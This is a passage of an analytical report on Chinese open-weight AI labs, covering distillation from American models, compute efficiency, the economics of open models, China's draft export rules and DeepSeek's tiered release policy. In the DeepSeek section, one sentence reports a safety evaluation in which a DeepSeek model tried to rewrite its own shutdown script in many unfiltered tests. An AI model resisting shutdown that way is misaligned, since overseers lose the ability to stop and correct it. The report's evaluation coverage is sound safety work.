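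Sharing saved Chinese labs work. Z.ai, for example, has used Muon, latent attention and sparse attention, none of which it had to develop. But published methods are not enough to keep a lab near the frontier. Raschka has pointed out that Mistral Large 3 has almost the same design as DeepSeek-V3, yet Mistral is far behind the leading Chinese labs. Chinese labs may understand one another's methods better, or they may have advantages that have nothing to do with sharing.

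### Did scarce chips force Chinese labs to be efficient?

A comparison with Meta suggests that DeepSeek used its training compute more efficiently. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's model was better. It came out five months later, but general progress in that time would explain only about a 1.5-fold reduction in compute.

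Much of the difference comes from Meta's design choice, though. Llama 3.1 405B used all of its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of them. DeepSeek's advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic was probably much smaller, since they could use mixtures of experts too.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks labs with less compute are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly. He notes that leading labs can test more ideas and that they invented modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. He also acknowledges that labs with few chips have more reason to try risky ideas that could save computation, and that a failed training run costs them far less than it costs a leading lab. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Lambert writes that it is misleading to claim Chinese labs are much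 more efficient. He thinks necessity has made them slightly more efficient, and that their approach to benchmarks makes them look closer to the frontier than they are.

By July he had moved partway to the opposite view. In Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, he said he was coming round to the idea that Chinese labs turn money into better models more efficiently, though he did not know why. Lower salaries, subsidies or suitable training could all play a part. Only some of these would mean that the labs use chips more efficiently, so we can't tell from his remark how much compute they save.

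### Distillation from American models

#### Accusations and replies

American companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It argued that the labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

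The numbers have since grown. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

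The US government makes a stronger claim than the companies. In an advisory of 8 September, the National Security Agency and two other agencies named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

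China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened retaliation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

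Chinese developers distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried the investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

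#### How much does it help?

In the clearest public experiment, from DeepSeek's paper on R1, a small model did far better when trained on a stronger model's answers than when trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and another on R1's answers. The first copy solved 47% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The second solved 72.6%, not far below R1's own 79.8%.

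The effect of distillation depends heavily on the subject and on the size of the model. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9% of the competition problems. Ho calculated that without distillation from R1, the Qwen models would have needed several times as much initial training compute to get the same score on GPQA, a science test, and more than a hundred times as much on a mathematics test. He distrusts the larger figure because distilled models often do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere.

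Broader evidence also suggests a several-fold gain. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, though distillation was only part of how Ai2 trained it. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation could shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably not close it. If he is right, distillation alone could explain Kimi's extra factor of 3.4.

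The amounts of data are large enough to matter. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Ai2's comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. Under the same assumption, the exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, though no outside source has published their average length.

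But the labs accused of the most distillation have not produced the best models. Anthropic has attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's models are better. In February, DeepSeek's total was so small that Interconnects considered its effect on the next DeepSeek model negligible. These figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so they are a poor guide to total distillation, but they suggest that the quantity of copied answers does not explain why the best Chinese labs are ahead of the others.

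Kimi K3 also shows how hard it is to trace the effect of distillation. US officials said that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, which came out only about five weeks before K3's launch. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this was too late for Fable to have had much effect on K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that researchers thought the claim lacked evidence and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Distilling older Claude and GPT models could still have helped K3.

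Properly measuring how much distillation helps would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the data from American models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against the practice, says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Test scores don't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do better at coding than at abstract puzzles, perhaps because coding is easier to distill, or because their developers put their limited resources into the more profitable skill. CNAS infers that distillation must be worthwhile because these companies would not otherwise go to so much trouble.

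#### Does it matter less as reinforcement learning grows?

Lambert thinks it does. A lab usually starts the later stages of training by having its model imitate good answers, which can come from another company's model. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those. As labs spend more on reinforcement learning, imitation contributes a smaller share of the final performance.

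Training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, is also not straightforward. Researchers working on open datasets have repeatedly found that the strongest model is not the best teacher, and nobody knows why. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and has no good examples of its own. He estimates it might save a few months in that field. His co-host, Florian Brand, argued that if distillation explained everything, any lab could catch up with K3 by training on K3's outputs.

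CNAS points out that a strong closed model can also help during reinforcement learning by grading the attempts of the model being trained. Grading is easy for arithmetic but difficult for a rewrite of an entire program. A model that has imitated better answers can also solve harder problems when reinforcement learning begins, so it has more successes to learn from. Lambert replies that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that paying for Fable to grade them would be extremely expensive and slow. He is probably right about grading on that scale, but his objection is weaker for imitation before reinforcement learning, which requires far fewer answers.

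Distillation does not necessarily prevent a lab from overtaking the rival whose model it learns from. A White House memo of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, calling distillation a fragile foundation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, objects that distilled models were no longer consistently worse, citing GLM-5.1's cybersecurity abilities. Even so, a lab that depends on a rival's best model for training examples will usually have to wait for that model to come out.

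Openness also lets other labs benefit from one lab's distillation. Once a Chinese lab has trained on American models' outputs and published its own model, every other lab can train on that model's outputs instead. For example, the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

### Following a known path

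A lab that follows others knows which ideas are worth trying. After OpenAI showed in September 2024 that long reasoning worked, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 used ten times as much. Ho gives a similar example from biology. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

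A Moonshot engineer gave a similar explanation when Lambert asked publicly why Chinese labs needed so much less money. The engineer said it helped that the labs were trying to catch up rather than push the frontier.

Having a visible path to follow is probably the largest reason the lag is months and not years, since it accounts for most of the nine months that equally good methods explain. But the path was just as visible to Mistral and Meta, and both fell behind the leading Chinese labs in 2025, so it does more to explain why catching up is possible than why Chinese labs in particular managed it.

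### Researchers and rented chips

Hiring from American labs explains less. American labs pay more, and Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some senior people have left for Chinese companies, including Wu Yonghui, who went from Google to ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent. But neither joined DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which made most of the best Chinese open models.

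Chinese labs rely more on young people trained in China. Brand described teams of 200 or 300 researchers in their mid-twenties who all work on a single model and take on no side projects. The labs also have far fewer customers to support than OpenAI does. Lambert thinks such distractions hurt a lab more than people realise. Neither he nor Brand tried to measure the effect.

Access to foreign chips has helped. In July 2026 Lambert said that Chinese labs' use of restricted chips, whether smuggled or located in countries such as Malaysia, had increased massively in the previous six to nine months. Chinese chips can also handle some training. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claimed to have trained its latest LongCat model entirely on them, and Brand thought this was very likely true. But according to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei's chips, failed, and went back to Nvidia's, which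 delayed the release considerably.

Hidden chips make the overall compute gap smaller than official export figures suggest. They do not explain Kimi K2 Thinking's efficiency, though, because the estimate of its training compute is based on the model's size and the number of training tokens, not a count of Moonshot's chips. Hidden chips would mainly have been used for experiments before the final run and for reinforcement learning.

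In November 2026, Chinese labs began to lose some access to both American models and foreign chips. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. One source said better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Moonshot's work, so the company had begun to distill from Google's and Meta's models. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and a source partly blamed the safeguards. The new US rule on overseas data centres could delay the model until 2027.

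These delays suggest that both distillation and rented chips matter, but their effects will be hard to separate because the two restrictions tightened at almost the same time. Z.ai's delay is slightly better evidence about distillation, since the company had fallen behind before the chip-rental rule could have had much effect, and it has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, and models that large can be delayed for ordinary technical reasons.

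### Chinese publishers and their closed rivals

Some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, including ByteDance with Doubao and, for much of the period, Alibaba with its Max models. They face the same export controls as developers that publish their models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, and can hire from the same universities. If publishing a model helps its developer, DeepSeek and Moonshot should get better results than these rivals from the same amount of compute.

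The few available figures favour the publishers:

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute | Level on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning version | Open | July 2025 | About 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 145.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About level with OpenAI's o3 |

The first compute figure comes from applying the usual rule of thumb to 22 billion active parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Max used more than three times as much compute as either open model for roughly the same result. ByteDance has not published enough for the same calculation, but Ho guesses that its closed model, Doubao Pro, was also inefficient for its size.

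Openness probably doesn't explain these differences. Alibaba made both Qwen models, so it could apply whatever it learned from publishing to the closed one too. The two open models in the table reason at length before answering, while the first version of Qwen3-Max mainly answered directly. Training a model to reason raises its score for relatively little compute. Qwen3-Max's score is also quite uncertain. Lambert has noticed that Alibaba's largest models tend to rank lower than its small ones, and thinks this is probably because the company has many other priorities.

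Labs that publish their models also differ from closed developers in other ways. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrate on building one strong model, while ByteDance and Alibaba have huge consumer businesses to serve. Labs that publish may depend more on distillation. Kevin Xu argues in his newsletter, Interconnected, that losing distillation would hurt independent labs the most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. But Anthropic's figures for Alibaba suggest that at least one large company still found it useful. The decision to publish can also be a result of performance, since Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models only after DeepSeek's success.

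The greatest difficulty is that closed developers can use everything the publishers release. In March 2025 ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an improved version of DeepSeek's GRPO that, among other changes, skips problems when all attempts succeed or all fail. They tested it on an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the same size as in DeepSeek's own experiment. The trained model solved 50% of the competition problems, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's, after half as many training steps. ByteDance had built on work by two rivals and could use the result in Doubao, but those rivals could also use the method because ByteDance had published it.

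A comparison of Chinese companies can therefore detect only benefits that stay with the publisher, such as easier recruitment or outside improvements to its own model. If open research made every Chinese lab twice as efficient, ByteDance would gain as much as DeepSeek, and the comparison would show no benefit.

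## Do developers stay open as they near the frontier, and who pays?

Developers tend to publish their models while they are behind and keep their best ones closed once they lead. The main exceptions are Moonshot and DeepSeek, which still publish the weights of their strongest models. But neither has yet had the world's most capable model, which is when a developer would lose the most by publishing. An open model earns its developer much less than a closed one of similar quality, so most open developers depend on investors or a parent company to pay for training.

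### Why open models earn less

Only a closed developer and its licensed partners can sell its model, so they can charge well above the cost of running it, and the developer can spend the difference on chips for the next one. Once a developer publishes its weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the model. Nagle and Yue explain in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that these hosts compete on price and speed, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing power.

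A developer recovers its training cost, F, when

s × q × (p − c) ≥ F

Here q is the number of tokens all customers use, s is the share the developer serves itself, p is the price per token and c is the cost of the computing power. Publishing the weights may increase q, but it lowers both s and p.

On OpenRouter, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens between May and September 2025, and open models cost 23 cents, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* If both kinds cost 20 cents per million tokens to run and $100 million to train, the closed developer would recover its training cost after selling about 60 trillion tokens. The open developer would have to sell about 3,300 trillion, even if it served every customer itself. The 20 cents is an assumption, and closed models may well cost more to run, but a developer with such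 a thin margin has to sell an enormous number of tokens to recover its training cost.

The common estimate that closed models take about 80% of tokens and more than 95% of revenue also comes from Nagle and Yue's study. It covers only OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the market. Nagle told Eastwood that the site attracts people who are unusually willing to use open models, so the closed share could be higher elsewhere. But the study left out open models that companies run on their own machines or customise.

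Benchmark scores do not explain why people pay so much more for closed models. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models when they came out, and usually matched a closed model within 13 weeks of its release. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching is expensive, or that customers trust certain brands or avoid foreign models, but they could not separate these explanations. Customers may also have noticed weaknesses in open models that benchmarks miss.

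Nagle and Yue estimate that users would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of all spending in the market, if they had always switched to an open model when it was both better and cheaper. This is discouraging for open developers, because customers would have kept that money. Developers of open models could take over most of the use of AI and still earn far less than closed labs do now.

Vercel, a web-hosting company that also passes customers' requests to AI models, has more recent figures. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4% of the spending, so closed models cost about ten times as much per token. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the open share of tokens had reached 62%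 by 22 August.

Better open models seem to earn more. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, to 8.6%, and that Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90% of the growth. Most of the increase in use of Moonshot's models came from the new Kimi K3. But these figures measure customer spending, some of which may have gone to other companies hosting the models.

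### Who pays for training

Z.ai's revenue was about $105 million in 2025. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026). So Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.4 billion, or 13 times Z.ai's revenue for the whole year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 150 times Z.ai's revenue.

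Closed labs also need outside money, because their revenue does not cover all their costs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. But closed labs can offer investors a large business that is growing quickly.

The most direct way for open developers to raise money is to sell access to their own models, as Moonshot and Z.ai do. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also requires large hosts to reach an agreement with the company. Chinese startups, as Webster notes, have too few chips to serve every user, so they lose less revenue to other hosts than they would with chips to spare.

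Some developers have a parent company that can fund them from another business. Alibaba can pay for Qwen with income from its online shops and cloud services, and people who build on Qwen may later rent Alibaba's servers. On 30 June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan published the 1.6-trillion-parameter model LongCat-2.0. Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips, according to Trivium China (2026). Few startups could afford a cluster of that size. DeepSeek also started with money from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer.

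Other developers have turned to investors. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each raised more than half a billion dollars. In October DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). That is more than 140 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue. Popular open models probably helped attract this money. Webster writes that other Chinese startups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how useful an open release can be for finding investors and staff.

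The Chinese state's contribution is much harder to measure. A government policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, calls for a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and for the use of three to five general-purpose large models across manufacturing, but these goals don't show how much the state spends. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary that describes Chinese developers as having more limited access to financing, which has led them to focus on efficiency and winning users.

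In the United States, Nvidia and Amazon can earn money from open models by selling chips or computing power, so their models do not have to make a profit on their own. But the companies can cut the funding when their priorities change.

### A different market, or a shortage of money?

Lambert expects open and closed models to do well in different markets. In a June 2026 Interconnects essay, he argues that people who depend on coding agents will always pay for the best one. He would pay $2,000 a month for the current tools. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in five to ten years.

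Lambert thinks open models will grow more slowly, through many cheaper uses. A company might customise an open model for one routine task, such as sorting invoices, and never replace it. Many companies would earn money from such work, including hosts, cloud providers and firms that help with customisation. Lambert expects these companies' combined value to be much greater than that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

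This forecast is optimistic about open models, but it doesn't support the ecosystem view. Most of the money would go to companies that run and adapt models, not to those that train them. A customer that never replaces its model also gives developers little reason to build a better one. Lambert expects open developers to eventually stop trying to match Claude and GPT and make models for these cheaper uses instead, possibly because research becomes too expensive for them.

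Weijin Research's *Open-source AI Models May Slip Down the Rankings* puts more weight on the risk that open developers will run short of money. Closed labs can reinvest customer revenue, while open developers have no comparable income. Chinese labs have relied on strong benchmark scores to attract funding, and the article suggests they may run short first. The effects would appear over months, as labs cut back on one investment after another.

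The article draws on Lambert's earlier writing, so the two forecasts are not independent. Both predict that closed labs will be better funded at the frontier. They differ mainly on whether open developers will choose a different market or lack the money to stay in the current one. DeepSeek's reported $15 billion is evidence against an immediate shortage, at least for the best-known Chinese lab. But investors who put in that much money will want a return, and being the only seller of a strong model is one of the most obvious ways to provide one.

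### Closed flagships in the spring of 2026

Some Chinese developers had already begun to keep more models closed. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a news digest apparently compiled by AI agents, reports that in April 2026 Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai released their latest models as proprietary, while Moonshot published Kimi K2.6. The digest is a weak source, but the report fits Alibaba's earlier practice of publishing many Qwen models and keeping its Max models closed.

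Z.ai soon went back to publishing its best models. It released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 was also available to download by October. Meituan published LongCat-2.0 at the end of June and Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, so Chinese developers did not begin a general retreat from open models in the spring.

The reversals also show that a single closed release is poor evidence of a lasting change in policy. A company may sell a model exclusively for a few months and then publish it, or keep one version closed and publish another. Customers and researchers who depend on a developer's open models cannot be sure that the next one will be open.

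### China's rules on exporting models

The Chinese government may end up deciding whether its companies stay open. Webster notes that it could already stop them from publishing weights, through legal or other means, and infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see these releases as an unacceptable risk. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a future crackdown than political dissent, because the government already tightly controls the domestic internet.

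#### The July talks

By early July 2026, Chinese officials had spent about a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the commerce ministry led the talks, which covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI startups, which could make it harder for open developers to raise money.

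At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed limits on releasing AI models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced ones would require a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or not release them publicly. AI companies reportedly warned regulators against tighter controls.

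#### The October draft

The rules the government proposed on 16 October were much milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement No. 48, would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. It leaves out technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

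A ministry spokesperson explained how the draft would treat different ways of offering a model abroad. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the main cases:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, app or website | No export licence needed |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, issued almost as soon as the company applies |
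| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Falls under export controls |

The draft therefore favours open releases over some private deals. A Chinese lab could probably publish a restricted model more easily than install it for a single foreign customer.

But the government could later change the terms of an automatic licence. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is still allowing the release of open models but making clear that it can stop it. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said in October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The account also said that the rules would ban exports of large models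 trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

The draft is less clear about hacking ability. The proposal, reported in EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's publicly available model, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. If officials treated that ability as a banned technology, the automatic licence for open releases might not cover the next GLM model. If they banned only specialised hacking tools, most general models would be unaffected.

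The proposed controls also depend on how advanced a technology is. They target top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026), and the ministry has promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced (ifeng, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). A Chinese lab would therefore come under more scrutiny as its models approached the frontier, and less if it fell behind.

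### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that follows similar logic. The company still prefers to release its models' weights, but it now requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing it. DeepSeek might consider a model safe enough to offer on its own website but not safe enough to release for download. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that, for every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek will run tests without the safety filters used on its servers, because those filters do not come with the weights.

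These filters can make a large difference. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For each one, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open model and with the best closed ones. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three levels:

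| Level | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, safety measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and written evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

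DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams such as security, law and product development, and can invite outside experts. The company also requires its safety testers to work independently of the staff who manage releases.

Because the levels are relative, a model's level can change when other companies release new models. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is better at hacking than any open model but worse than the best closed ones, which puts it at L2. If Moonshot then published a better hacking model, DeepSeek's would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval for that risk. This is reasonable if attackers can already get the more capable model, but one lab's decision to publish can then make it easier for another to do the same. A model at L3 could likewise drop to L2 a few months later as closed labs improve theirs, so DeepSeek could keep publishing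 its models after a delay.

DeepSeek has not ruled out publishing a frontier model. Its AI risk management policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not commit the company to releasing its full safety analysis. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, cautions that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will follow their own safety rules when doing so costs them money.

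### The American debate

American policy has mostly encouraged companies to publish models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, shortly before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan called for leading American open models.

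The government has since restricted some closed models. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so any effective restriction on an open model would have to come before publication.

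Some American experts want Washington to regulate the use of Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. Supporters of American open models, including the signatories of Microsoft's open letter, worry about leaving open models to China. Weijin Research expects more attempts to restrict open models but doubts they will work, because developers in other countries can publish similar ones. This objection is much weaker at the frontier, where so far only a few American companies have had the most capable models.

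### Followers publish and leaders withhold

A company has more to lose by publishing a model when that model is the best available. It gives up the high price it could charge as the only seller, and it gives rivals a model they can study, modify and use to train their own. A company that is behind gives up little revenue, because few customers would have paid much for a second-best model, and it may gain users, staff and investors.

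Several companies have changed their policies in the way this reasoning predicts:

| Developer | Situation | Decision | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ahead in language models from GPT-3 in 2020 | Kept its flagships closed after publishing GPT-2 | Yes |
| Mistral | Probably had the best open model in late 2023 | Closed its next flagship, then returned to open flagships in 2025 after falling behind | Yes |
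| Baidu | Lost ground to DeepSeek in early 2025 | Gave up its commitment to closed models | Yes |
| Alibaba | Has the most widely used family of open models | Publishes many Qwen models but has kept Max models closed | Partly |
| ByteDance | Behind the American leaders | Keeps its Doubao flagship closed | No |
| Moonshot | Has the strongest open model | Still publishes its best model | No, so far |

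Meta has changed course more than once, and now publishes open models weaker than its best closed one. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models became prominent as Chinese developers scrambled to catch up after ChatGPT launched in 2022. So some of the link between openness and a company's position at the frontier comes from companies choosing to publish because they are behind.

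The exceptions show that closeness to the frontier is not the only influence on whether developers release their models openly. ByteDance has a huge consumer business and less need for the attention that an open release brings. Webster observes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed, perhaps because they already have customers who will pay for them. Meta, by contrast, could afford to publish a model close to the frontier in 2024 because its income came from advertising.

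Moonshot and DeepSeek are the most important exceptions, but they have not yet been in OpenAI's position. Both Chinese companies still have strong reasons to publish. Many American customers will not send data to China, for example, and neither company has enough chips to serve every user. Those reasons might persist even if either company reached the frontier, but it would have to weigh them against much larger potential revenue, the Chinese government's growing interest in controlling advanced AI and, in DeepSeek's case, its own L3 rules.

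A developer near the frontier can also limit what it gives away without closing its models completely. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro to its own customers 11 days before it published the weights, and it deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability first. Moonshot could lengthen the delay to several months or publish only smaller versions. Either step would let it earn more from its best models and still call itself an open developer, but the best open model would fall further behind the frontier.

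## Does a country need the frontier if its models are the most used?

A country whose open models stay a few months behind could still gain from having the rest of the world use them. If AI changes the economy slowly, and slightly older models do most jobs nearly as well as the newest ones, wide use may well be worth more than a short lead. But the lead is worth more if the leader can use it to do something that followers can't undo. So far the gains from wide use are mostly forecasts, while the lead has brought at least one concrete advantage, in cryptography.

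### The physical loop

Luong describes a digital loop, in which developers adapt published models and attract more users, and a physical loop in factories, warehouses and robots. In the physical loop, a manufacturer trains a small open model further for one job, such as spotting faulty parts. Cameras and sensors on the production line record data that engineers couldn't get from the web. Engineers use the data to improve the model, the manufacturer gives it harder jobs, and those jobs produce richer data. Small models don't need the most advanced chips, so Luong thinks American export controls do little to slow this process.

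Open models do make it cheaper to start. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although both scored the same on Artificial Analysis's index. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who argued that small models can handle most of an AI agent's routine subtasks for a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of the largest ones. But a factory in Ohio or Bavaria can download the same Chinese models, so China's advantage here is its huge manufacturing base rather than its open models.

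It is much less clear how many Chinese factories use such models. Luong's main example is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspects products using high-definition cameras. The system cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saves a little over 1 million yuan ($140,000) a year. These gains are useful but small. Luong doesn't say whether the plant uses an open language model, and factories had automated visual inspection long before language models existed. Microsoft put AI adoption in late 2025 at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States, but it counted people, not machines, and had weaker data for China.

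The loop is most likely to break when the data have to reach a model developer. The Guangdong plant has no obvious reason to send its footage to Alibaba, and footage of one production line may not help a model much with another. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, wrote in the People's Daily in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered". Accounting rules issued in 2023 let Chinese companies count data as an asset on their balance sheets, which gives them a reason to collect more, but perhaps also a reason not to give any away. The robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier have published training data, but American robot makers can use the data too.

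Even if developers get the data, the data still have to improve their next general model. Shanghai AI Lab turned a small Qwen model into one that controls robots, so a language model can help robotics. Luong gives no example of the reverse, in which robot or factory data improved a later Qwen model. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expect that AI will need experience of the physical world to become truly general. If they are right, factory data could eventually provide another route to the frontier, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

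In a more modest version of the argument, China would profit from selling AI infrastructure even if no data ever came back. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as the default supplier of infrastructure for AI in machines and connected industries, especially in developing countries that want to build up manufacturing. China already sells these countries wireless networks and devices, and it can offer cheap models alongside them.

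### Chips, standards and influence

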